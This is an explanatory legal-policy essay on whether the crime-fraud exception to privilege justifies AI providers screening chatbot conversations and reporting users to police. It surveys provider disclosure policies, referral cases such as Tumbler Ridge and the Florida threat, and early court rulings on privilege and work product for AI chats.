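# Does the crime-fraud exception to privilege justify AI providers in monitoring and reporting user conversations?

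## Privilege, confidentiality and the argument from the crime-fraud exception

The companies that run AI chatbots (providers) store what people type into them, and many automatically check it for signs of misuse (screening). Sometimes a provider also reports a user to the police without any authority having asked it to (a referral). In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a written-threats charge. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State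 Justified?*, use the two cases to show that a provider risks exposing someone who only wrote threatening words if it reports them, and failing to stop someone who meant them if it does not.

One possible defense of screening and referral comes from the law of evidence. American courts protect what clients tell their lawyers more firmly than almost any other communication, but they withdraw that protection when the client used the lawyer to further a crime or fraud. If even conversations with a lawyer lose protection in such cases, the argument goes, conversations with a chatbot should not be better protected. Whether this argument works depends on which kind of secrecy is at issue, because the law recognizes several.

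### Privilege, confidentiality and privacy

Evidentiary privilege is a right to keep certain confidential communications from being demanded or used as evidence in legal proceedings. Courts grant it sparingly because each privilege deprives them of evidence. The law professor Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, quotes the Supreme Court's old principle that the public "has a right to every man's evidence". The recognized exceptions to this principle include communications between lawyer and client, psychotherapist and patient, husband and wife, and clergy and penitent. Privilege protects the communication, not the facts in it. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, imagine a client who tells his lawyer "I robbed the bank" and writes the same thing in his diary the next night. Prosecutors cannot obtain the conversation, but they can use the diary if they find it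 in a lawful search.

The duty of confidentiality is a professional's obligation not to reveal a client's or patient's information to anyone. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, cites the American Bar Association's model rule for lawyers, which forbids revealing information about a representation unless the client consents, the work itself implies permission, or a listed exception applies. This duty is wider than privilege because it applies outside court as well as in it, and covers information from any source, such as a client's neighbor. It is also weaker, since a court can order a lawyer to disclose confidential information that no privilege covers. The duty binds only members of the profession. Vyas notes that it does not apply to AI systems, and Cheon and colleagues take the same view of the companies behind them.

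Ordinary data privacy is the weakest of these protections. It consists of statutes on how organizations collect, keep and share personal data, and a company's promises in its terms of service. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people rights to see and delete their data, but Robbins points out that it creates no evidentiary privilege for AI conversations, and that a provider can change its terms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy statute, protects certain records held by certain organizations but permits disclosure under court orders and qualifying subpoenas, while a patient's talk with a psychotherapist may also be privileged. Most chatbot conversations have only data privacy protection, though some litigants have argued in court for more.

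The attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, and only the client can waive it. Roth and Wexler note that a lawyer who leaks a client's secret without permission generally does not destroy the privilege. The privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly and lawyers can advise them well, which helps people stay within the law and narrows the gap between clients who know the legal system and those who do not. Scholars disagree about why this is worth the lost evidence. Some argue that courts lose little, because clients would never have made the damaging statements without the privilege. Others accept that courts lose evidence but defend the privilege on grounds of dignity, arguing that someone in legal trouble should be able to talk safely to at least one person who is on their side.

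Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not cover communications in which a client seeks help with a continuing or future crime or fraud. The Supreme Court wrote in *Clark v. United States* (1933) that a client who seeks help with a fraud "will have no help from the law". Suppose a shop owner asks her lawyer to draft invoices for goods that never existed, so that she can borrow money against them. If prosecutors later investigate the loan, a court can order the lawyer to produce the drafts and testify about the request. If she had gone to the lawyer only after taking the loan, to ask how to defend herself, the conversation would have stayed privileged even if she had admitted everything. The privilege exists so that people can get legal advice, which does not include help with committing fraud.

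### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument from this exception to the conduct of providers runs as follows.

1. Courts give talk between client and lawyer the strongest protection that the law offers to private conversation.
2. Courts withdraw even that protection when the client uses the talk to further a crime or fraud.
3. Talk between a user and a chatbot has less protection than talk between client and lawyer.
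4. A purpose bad enough to defeat the stronger protection is bad enough to defeat the weaker one.
5. So a user who seeks a chatbot's help with serious misuse (preparing grave harm, such as an attack on people, a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack) has no claim to secrecy for that conversation.
6. So the provider may screen conversations and report such users, or must.

Premises 1 and 2 are fair summaries of the law, and premise 3 is true of most chatbot use. Premise 4, though intuitive, treats two different kinds of protection as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. Under the crime-fraud exception, the client loses the right to refuse a demand for evidence. A chatbot user is protected mostly by a company's promise, along with some statutory limits on what the company may do with stored data. The fact that a client can lose that right does not settle when a company may depart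 from its promise or those limits.

Premise 3 also creates a problem for the people who would most want to use it, because the less protection a conversation has, the less there is for an exception to remove. A provider that owes its users no secrecy needs no exception to read their messages, so the crime-fraud rule adds nothing. If lawmakers did give chatbot conversations a privilege, the exception would matter a good deal, but so would the conditions that courts attach to it.

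Step 6 combines three claims that need separate support: that a provider *may monitor* conversations, that it *may report* them to the state, and that it *must report* them. On the first, Step 5 concerns conversations whose purpose someone already knows, whereas monitoring screens everybody's conversations to find those few. The second needs its own support because a provider can monitor without reporting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists revoking access among the actions the company takes when it detects someone trying to plan violence, and in the Tumbler Ridge case its only action in June 2025 was a suspension. The third claim asserts a duty, which a user's loss of protection cannot create by itself. The exception lets a court question the shop owner's lawyer, but it does not oblige the lawyer to call prosecutors first.

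Cheon and colleagues give a more systematic reason for keeping the claims apart. They use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that people always share information in some setting and that each setting has its own norms about where the information may go. The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality. If any of these changes, the flow needs a new justification under the theory.

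Cheon and colleagues then divide the path from chatbot to courtroom into five stages. In the conversation, the chatbot uses the user's words to produce an answer. At detection, an automated system checks them for risks. At review, a member of staff reads them. At referral, the company sends them to the police, perhaps with account details. In later use, prosecutors seek punishment with material that the company disclosed to prevent harm. Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review if the provider discloses their scope and standards, and they demand strict conditions for referral. They start from the premise that a provider should use conversations only to respond unless it can justify more. They acknowledge that this is a value judgment, not a finding about what users expect, and someone who rejects it will put the burden of proof elsewhere. Even then, an argument that justifies one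 stage does not automatically justify the next.

### What "precedent" could mean here

The crime-fraud exception is not, in the strict sense, a precedent for AI providers monitoring and reporting user conversations. A precedent in that sense is a ruling that a court must follow because a higher court in the same system has already decided the same legal question. Crime-fraud rulings can bind courts in this way when someone claims privilege over a communication that an opponent wants as evidence. Whether a company may search its own logs, or send them to the police without being asked, is a different legal question, so courts don't have to follow those rulings when they decide it.

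A looser sense is persuasive analogy, in which judges or legislators may borrow a line of reasoning if the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Rules can spread widely this way. In *Tarasoff*, a case about a patient who told his therapists that he meant to kill a woman and then killed her, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person threatened by a dangerous patient. The decision did not bind courts in other states, yet Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more that permit therapists to disclose threats, and only four that have recognized no such duty in any form. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes it as legally plausible that a court would extend the duty to AI programs that act as psychotherapists, and raises the question of how far obligations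 to monitor and report would then spread among cars, smart speakers and other connected devices.

Robbins shows where such borrowing can fail. He argues that the law "protects relationships, not functionalities"; a calculator does an accountant's sums, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. His target is the proposal to create a privilege for AI conversations, but the objection applies equally to borrowing only the exception. A provider that denies resembling a law office when users ask for secrecy can't easily rely on that resemblance when it wants to report them. The provider's defenders could reply that they don't need the resemblance, only the claim that if a stronger protection gives way, so does a weaker one. That reply depends entirely on premise 4.

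The loosest reading drops the legal rules and keeps the moral principle that secrecy granted by society for a good purpose should not protect someone who uses it to hurt others. Most people would probably accept this principle, and it gives some support to reporting in extreme cases. But it is so general that it would support a judge's order, a provider's referral and a worried friend's phone call equally well, and it does not specify who should decide, how sure they should be, or what they should do next.

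### Who comes nearest to making the argument

The nearest proposals would create a new privilege for AI conversations, with exceptions. DT Next's *Chatbot confessions* reprints a late-2025 *New York Times* essay in which the historian Nils Gilman calls for an "AI interaction privilege". It would protect conversations in which a user seeks counsel or works through emotions from forced disclosure in court. Gilman sets two separate limits. The AI service would have to disclose if it reasonably believed that a user posed an immediate danger or had already caused harm. And if someone used AI to plan or carry out a crime, the conversation would be "discoverable under judicial oversight".

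So even in Gilman's scheme, the obligation to report comes from the therapist's duty to warn, and the crime-fraud limit only makes the conversation available to a court. Gilman's reporting duty is in one respect much harsher than the crime-fraud exception, since it covers harm the user has already done. Attorney-client privilege protects a client's admission of a past crime if it was made to get legal advice. *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), a response to the essay on the legal blog Simple Justice, rejects the whole plan. It argues that the law protects talk with lawyers and doctors because of the nature of those relationships, and that the better remedy is to make chatbots warn users that their words are not privileged and can be used against them in court.

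Others treat the exception as a standard part of any privilege. Roth and Wexler argue that existing privilege law already covers some conversations in which a client uses a chatbot to get effective help from a lawyer, and reassure skeptics that exceptions for exchanges enabling a crime or fraud "would still apply". The International Center for Law & Economics expects any AI privilege to need rules for fraud or criminal activity, imminent threats and public safety. Neither piece uses the crime-fraud exception to justify providers searching conversations or calling the police. Vyas asks how the exception would apply to ChatGPT conversations but leaves the question open.

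The closest statement on monitoring comes from OpenAI's chief executive. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) writes that conversations with AI deserve the level of protection that society gives to talk with a doctor or lawyer, but that "like privilege in other categories, there will be certain exceptions". His examples are automated monitoring for "potential serious misuse" and possible human review of the gravest risks, including threats to life and plans to harm others. He mentions contacting the authorities only for users under 18 who are thinking of suicide, when harm is imminent and the company cannot reach their parents. The comparison with privilege is loose, because a court applies the crime-fraud exception to particular communications that someone has asked for, while OpenAI monitors all the time and decides for itself what counts as an exception. Ryan Calo, responding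 to Altman's comparison with therapists in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), doubts that the protection would necessarily hold where harm is pending.

The case that providers *must* report rests on *Tarasoff*, not the crime-fraud exception. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the extension to AI companies "appealing", since they hear about violent thoughts and most already have systems that detect worrying conversations. Lior's version contains a step very close to premises 3 and 4. She observes that therapists must break a strict duty of confidentiality to warn a victim, whereas confidentiality norms in software are weak, which makes a duty to protect easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist. This is a good reason to think that such a duty faces fewer obstacles, but it does not establish the duty. Lior bases the duty itself on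 what *Tarasoff* required, which was special knowledge of a danger posed by a person for whom one bears some particular responsibility. She expects courts to decide case by case whether a provider's dealings with its users meet that requirement.

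## How AI providers screen conversations and report users

How much a provider knows about a dangerous user depends on which conversations its software checks and which of those a person reads. OpenAI's April 2026 notice, *Our commitment to community safety*, is the fullest account any provider has published of its process. The other large American providers disclose only parts of theirs.

### From conversation to flag

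The first safeguard is the chatbot's refusal to help with violence, which does not itself send the conversation to anyone else. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer factual, historical or preventive questions without operational detail. For example, it should tell a student why a bombing campaign failed, but not tell anyone how to build the bomb.

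OpenAI announced tighter limits on ChatGPT's answers in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct an attack, whatever their reason for asking. It will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their accounts show no sign of violent intent. A historian of terrorism will therefore get less detail too, but nobody has to read her conversations to judge her motives.

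Separate software checks conversations for signs of danger or misuse. At OpenAI it includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These tools check both what users write and how they behave. When they find a possible problem, they produce a flag, an automated mark that sends the conversation or account to a person. The software processes every user's text, but no person sees it before a flag is produced.

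Less is public about Anthropic's system. Police investigators in the Florida case wrote that the platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). In its privacy policy, which Cheon and colleagues reproduce in part, Anthropic says only that its systems may flag inputs or outputs for harmful content or possible violations of its rules.

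A provider can screen only the conversations it can read. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026. The mode processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware that the company cannot see into. Meta can't easily refer these conversations to the police, and it can't step in to prevent harm. A provider's ability to screen therefore depends on how it builds its product, and it could choose a design that prevents screening.

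### Human review and the responses short of referral

OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged material, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the company's rules, conclude that the user may carry out violence, or pass the case on for closer review. They therefore use the same material both to enforce the company's terms and to predict what a user will do. To predict violence, they have to guess about a person they have never met, whereas they can often tell from the text alone whether someone broke the rules.

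Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. The company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Constantin reports that under the October 2026 changes, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

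Some alerts go to a parent or trusted contact rather than the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Adults can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review every such notification, aiming to finish within an hour, and the contact receives no transcript. Cheon and colleagues point out that a company that can describe its alerts to a friend in this much detail could do the same for its reports to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. The other five companies that Cheon and colleagues studied have published nothing that rules out such referrals.

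### The decision to refer, and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases in more depth, with staff assessing the overall risk using "structured criteria" that the company has not published. It tells the police if a conversation points to an "imminent and credible" danger to other people. A user can meet this test without asking ChatGPT for any help, because it depends only on the danger.

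The decision whether to tell the police was central to the Tumbler Ridge case. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the perpetrator's account and sent it to human reviewers to check whether the user had broken the rules and decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the killings in February 2026, when the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching repeat violators had missed, and reported it to the police.

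The software and the reviewers found the user, but the case did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police, and the ban apparently did not keep the same person off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that the change was under way before the shooting. She did not say whether OpenAI had re-examined accounts it banned under the old criteria.

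The looser standard is awkward to apply. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so no attack was imminent in June 2025 in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" but no longer requires the user to mention a time, so staff have to infer imminence from something else, such as the user's tone or persistence. Cheon and colleagues accept that the looser standard reduces the chance of missing an attack, but warn that it may mean reporting people for what they might do, even when their conversations contain no plan. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. British Columbia claims that OpenAI could have prevented them and has sued the company, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026).

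### What six companies disclose

Users can learn a company's standards only from what it publishes. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from six US companies, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and policies on government requests. They drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based partly on the rules that let health professionals and communications companies disclose private information to prevent harm. They applied seven to the documents. Legislators would have to meet the eighth, which concerns how the state later uses a referred conversation.

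Some of the criteria are indispensable: a serious danger to life or physical safety, a judgment grounded in facts from the conversation, review by a person, a limit on what the company hands over, and advance notice of the standards. There is also a strong presumption that the threat must be imminent and the target identifiable, with an exception if a user is concretely preparing an attack and a person has confirmed both the intent and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Under these criteria, a company should not report a user to the police for venting "I want to kill them" with no sign of means, timing or preparation, but it should report one who writes that he will harm a specific person tonight with a knife he has. A user who has bought a gun for an attack but chosen no date or place falls under the exception for concrete preparation.

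Three evaluators, all of them authors of the study, judged each company on eight points, because they counted notice before and after a referral separately. They agreed unanimously on 41 of the 48 judgments and settled the other seven by majority. As they acknowledge, this agreement shows how consistently they applied their guidelines, not whether the guidelines are sound. Their main findings were:

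| Company | Harm that can lead to disclosure | Must it be imminent? | Who decides? | What users can learn in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned violence against others | Yes | Trained staff | The standard and the steps from detection to referral |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and threats to rights or property | No, imminent harm is one example | Not stated | The situations, and that detection can lead to referral |
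| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No, emergencies are one ground | Not stated | The situations |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not mentioned | Not stated | The situations |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not mentioned | Not stated | The purposes |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not mentioned | Not stated | The purposes |

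None of the six companies states that it refers a user only when the target is identifiable, and none specifies which facts must emerge before it calls the police. The Google and xAI provisions that Cheon and colleagues examined do not name the authorities as recipients. No company states that it tells users about a referral afterward, so a user it reports may find out when officers arrive. Users will often hear from the company when the police demand their records, because five of the six have a policy of notifying users about government requests for their data.

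A company can be more careful in practice than its published policies suggest. Anthropic does not say in its policies that a person reviews conversations before a referral, but in the Florida case a review team read the messages before the company contacted the police. Google, Meta and xAI tell users that staff may read their conversations, but not whether anyone must do so before a referral.

OpenAI discloses more about its procedure than the other five companies on any reading of its documents, but whether it limits referral to imminent physical danger depends on how those documents are interpreted. Its April 2026 safety notice ties referral to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, also reserves the right to share personal data with government authorities to protect OpenAI's rights or property, or if the company decides "in our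 sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms or the law. OpenAI does not state which document takes precedence. The evaluators at first treated the broader privacy policy as defining the scope of referral. They then adopted the principle that a provision specifically about referral takes precedence over a general one about sharing data, and reconsidered the seven judgments this affected. Under that principle, OpenAI limits referral to imminent physical danger, but if the general provisions take precedence, none of the six companies does.

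Both readings are defensible. Lawyers often let a specific rule override a general one, but they also often let a later rule override an earlier one, and here the general document is the later one. If someone uses ChatGPT to plan an insurance fraud, OpenAI could report him under the policy but would have no ground to do so under the notice. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to the privacy policy stating that referrals follow the safety notice. Until OpenAI does this, users can't treat the notice's narrow standard as a firm limit.

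Their results for two other companies also depend on interpretation. Anthropic's policy on government requests includes an emergency exception for "imminent physical harm or death." Cheon and colleagues took it to cover only cases in which the authorities ask first. If it also covers referrals that Anthropic initiates, the company has disclosed a more specific ground for them than the table suggests. Microsoft's statement about emergencies comes from a company-wide page, and nothing in the documents confirms that it applies to conversations with its chatbot, Copilot.

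### Weapons and cyber misuse

The narrow standard in OpenAI's notice fits threats of violence better than other serious misuse. OpenAI also prohibits weapons development and the destruction of property or systems, so it can ban someone who seeks help with a nerve agent or malicious software, but it is less clear whether it would report that person under the notice. An attack on a hospital's computers might endanger patients and so meet the standard, while the theft of a retailer's customer records would not. Weapons raise a problem of timing, because a person may need months to make one. OpenAI's flexible criteria might still allow a referral, as would the exception that Cheon and colleagues propose for concrete preparations.

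A company that wanted to report a hacker who threatened nobody's life would have to rely on the disclosure provisions with the fewest conditions. Microsoft may report limited information to the police if a customer, an employee or the company itself is the victim of a crime, which would cover much hacking. Anthropic may share data to prevent serious harm to property as well as to people, and its consumer terms reserve the right to report users' inputs, outputs or actions to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share data with "industry peers" as well as governments.

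The providers' usage policies do not supply the missing conditions for reporting users. OpenAI's policies mention reporting to outsiders only for child sexual abuse material, as Cheon and colleagues note, and Anthropic's policy covers detection and monitoring without setting conditions for external reports. Companies also publish general accounts of misuse. For example, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists threat intelligence reports and public reports on enforcement among the company's safety measures. But warning the public about a method of attack is very different from giving the police a user's name. OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its referrals concern weapons or cyberattacks.

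### Known referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country, agency or type of threat. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations it had drawn the referrals from.

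OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or roughly 400 a quarter. If that rate held steady over the summer, OpenAI made about half as many referrals to the authorities as it received requests from them. Its referrals far outnumbered emergency requests, with more than 200 referrals in three months against 28 emergency requests in the previous six. The same page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, which are a separate category because federal law requires them.

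OpenAI stated that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support. One describes a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter, because the same message may look like a plan or like fiction depending on the exchange around it.

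His detention began around June 20, counting back from his release, so this referral came before the quarter covered by OpenAI's total. The other report, by a Florida television station, concerns a cyberstalking case in the town of South Palm Beach. Neither case is much evidence about the other referrals.

OpenAI may disclose more in its Community Safety Report, which it has promised to publish every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of account bans. Even with an exact count of referrals, readers could not judge their value unless OpenAI also published how many reported users turned out to be dangerous.

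One of Anthropic's known referrals concerned a threat against its own chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the case from local newspaper reporting in San Francisco. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him. A company spokesperson said that the safeguards process had worked as intended. Nearly four days is a long time if the danger was urgent, though Anthropic may not have seen the message at once. Anthropic had good reason to act on a threat against its own staff, but it was also a less neutral judge of that threat.

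A few weeks later, early on September 26, the Florida woman wrote that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The following night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, the messages went to Anthropic's human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers reported them. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. It is a hard case under Cheon and colleagues' criteria because she named a target and a weapon but, as reported, no date. The justification for reporting her then depends on whether the rest of the conversation gave the reviewers reason to think she meant it.

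Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, along with Tumbler Ridge and a shooting at Florida State University, to show what is at stake when companies decide, largely in private, whether to involve the police. In the United States, they make that choice under emergency-disclosure rules that lawmakers designed for email and messaging.

### Later use by police and prosecutors

Once the police have a conversation, the company no longer controls how it is used. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied says it restricts this use, and Meta lists "investigating suspicious activity" among its reasons for sharing data.

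In Florida, prosecution followed the warning to police within days. Court records show that the woman was charged with a felony on September 30, four days after the first message, and that her arraignment was set for November 2. The charge falls under a state law against written threats of killing, injury, mass shootings or terrorism. TechSpot notes that the law applies only if the writer makes the threat in a way that lets another person view it. It is uncertain whether a message typed to a chatbot meets this condition. Prosecutors could argue that it does, because Anthropic's staff may read flagged conversations. If a court agreed, the provider's monitoring would help make the message a crime as well as reveal it. The law would probably not cover the same sentence in a paper diary that nobody else could read.

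Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge decide separately whether the state may punish a user for the conversation itself. The judge could examine whether the referral met their criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. They model this on a federal rule that bars using addiction-treatment records against a patient in criminal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. If a referral led the police to evidence of another crime, prosecutors could still use the conversation under the ordinary rules to prove that crime.

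## Whether chatbot conversations have any privilege to lose

Prosecutors who obtain a chatbot conversation can generally use it as evidence unless a privilege or another rule keeps it out. If no privilege covers the conversation, they don't need the crime-fraud exception. American courts began ruling on such conversations in early 2026, mostly in cases where people had used a chatbot to prepare for a legal dispute.

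### The Heppner ruling

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to prepare reports on his defense strategy and possible arguments. His lawyers had not suggested this, but they claimed attorney-client privilege over the documents. They argued that he had entered information he learned from them, made the documents to get their advice, and later shared the contents with them.

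In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal district court in New York rejected Heppner's claim that his conversations with Claude were privileged (Rakoff, 2026). Claude is not an attorney, and Judge Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim. He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but a client cannot make an unprivileged document privileged by giving it to a lawyer.

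On confidentiality, Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy. In it, the company told users that it collects what they type and what Claude answers, uses both for training, and may disclose data to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He stressed that Anthropic reserved the right to disclose data even without a subpoena. He concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, and that even information from his lawyers lost its privilege once he typed it into Claude.

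Prosecutors got the documents from Heppner's house under a search warrant, not from Anthropic. Rakoff did not mention the crime-fraud exception or consider whether Heppner had used Claude to further a fraud. If Heppner had discussed the same things with a lawyer, the exception would probably not have exposed them, because he was preparing to answer accusations about his past conduct. Without a privilege, a user who is defending himself has no more protection than one who is planning a crime, whereas the exception would remove protection only from the user planning a crime.

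### Protection for people preparing a case

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it did not cover documents Heppner had made on his own that did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Other judges have read the doctrine more broadly.

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled for the user in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan. The plaintiff was representing herself, and the defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her objection that they "cannot discover what I think". Patti agreed that the material was work product. According to the summary in Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive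 Work Product Privilege* (2026), he reasoned that people give up this protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that the opposite rule would nullify the protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment".

McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, so he and Rakoff did not disagree about it. Their reasoning about what a chatbot is can also be reconciled. Talking to a chatbot does not create the privilege, because a chatbot is not a lawyer, and it does not forfeit work product protection, because a chatbot is not an adversary.

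The disagreement over confidentiality is harder to reconcile. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado discrimination suit by another plaintiff without a lawyer, Braswell (2026) accepted that providers collect user data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not end all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to the messages in millions of Gmail accounts, and did not think that everyone with an account had forfeited confidentiality. She drew on Fourth Amendment rulings about stored email and phone location, while acknowledging that they belong to a different area of law. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to invite candor and simulate empathy.

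Braswell distinguished *Heppner*, reasoning that the federal rules for civil cases expressly protect material prepared by a party, and that someone without a lawyer is both client and advocate. She still ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool he had given the defendant's confidential information. She also barred both sides from entering such information into an AI service unless its provider was contractually forbidden to train on it or pass it on, and acknowledged that this would rule out most free and low-cost chatbots. So she thought users could expect some privacy, but she did not trust ordinary providers' terms to protect another party's secrets. Roth and Wexler add that her discussion of work product may not have been necessary to the decision, since the defendant had asked only for the tool's name.

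State judges extended the protection in June 2026. In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a Texas business judge privately reviewed (in camera) ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he ruled that a non-lawyer's chatbot conversations in preparation for litigation can qualify as work product. He protected most of the withheld conversations.

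A day later, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a lender's subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs of a defendant who was representing himself. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* quotes the defendant's complaint that this was a "fishing expedition". According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge held that using an AI tool neither surrenders confidentiality nor waives work product protection. This is nearly the opposite of Rakoff's view.

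Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counted at least eight opinions in roughly four months, all by trial-level judges and none yet reviewed on appeal. The opinions that favored protection treated the conversations as work product, not as attorney-client communications. When a plaintiff in *Jones v. Delta Air Lines* claimed attorney-client privilege to avoid saying whether she was consulting ChatGPT during her deposition, the court told her that the privilege requires an attorney. Work product protection covers preparation for litigation, so it won't help someone who asks a chatbot how to attack a school.

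In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors served a warrant on OpenAI for the ChatGPT conversations of Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, whom they had charged with defrauding investors. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reports that Kim's lawyer asked the judge on June 15 to block the demand, arguing that it was too broad and would reveal privileged communications. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided, and rejected the privilege challenge a week later. Roth and Wexler cite her order as an example of the rule that privilege does not stop investigators from seizing material under a valid warrant, though it can limit what they may search afterward. On that reading, she did not need to decide whether Kim's conversations were privileged.

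### Proposals for an AI privilege

Altman compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or lawyer, and he raised the need for "something like 'AI privilege'" in a June 2025 post that Roth and Wexler quote. A federal judge could create such a privilege without Congress. The Supreme Court created one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), after finding that it served interests important enough to outweigh the lost evidence.

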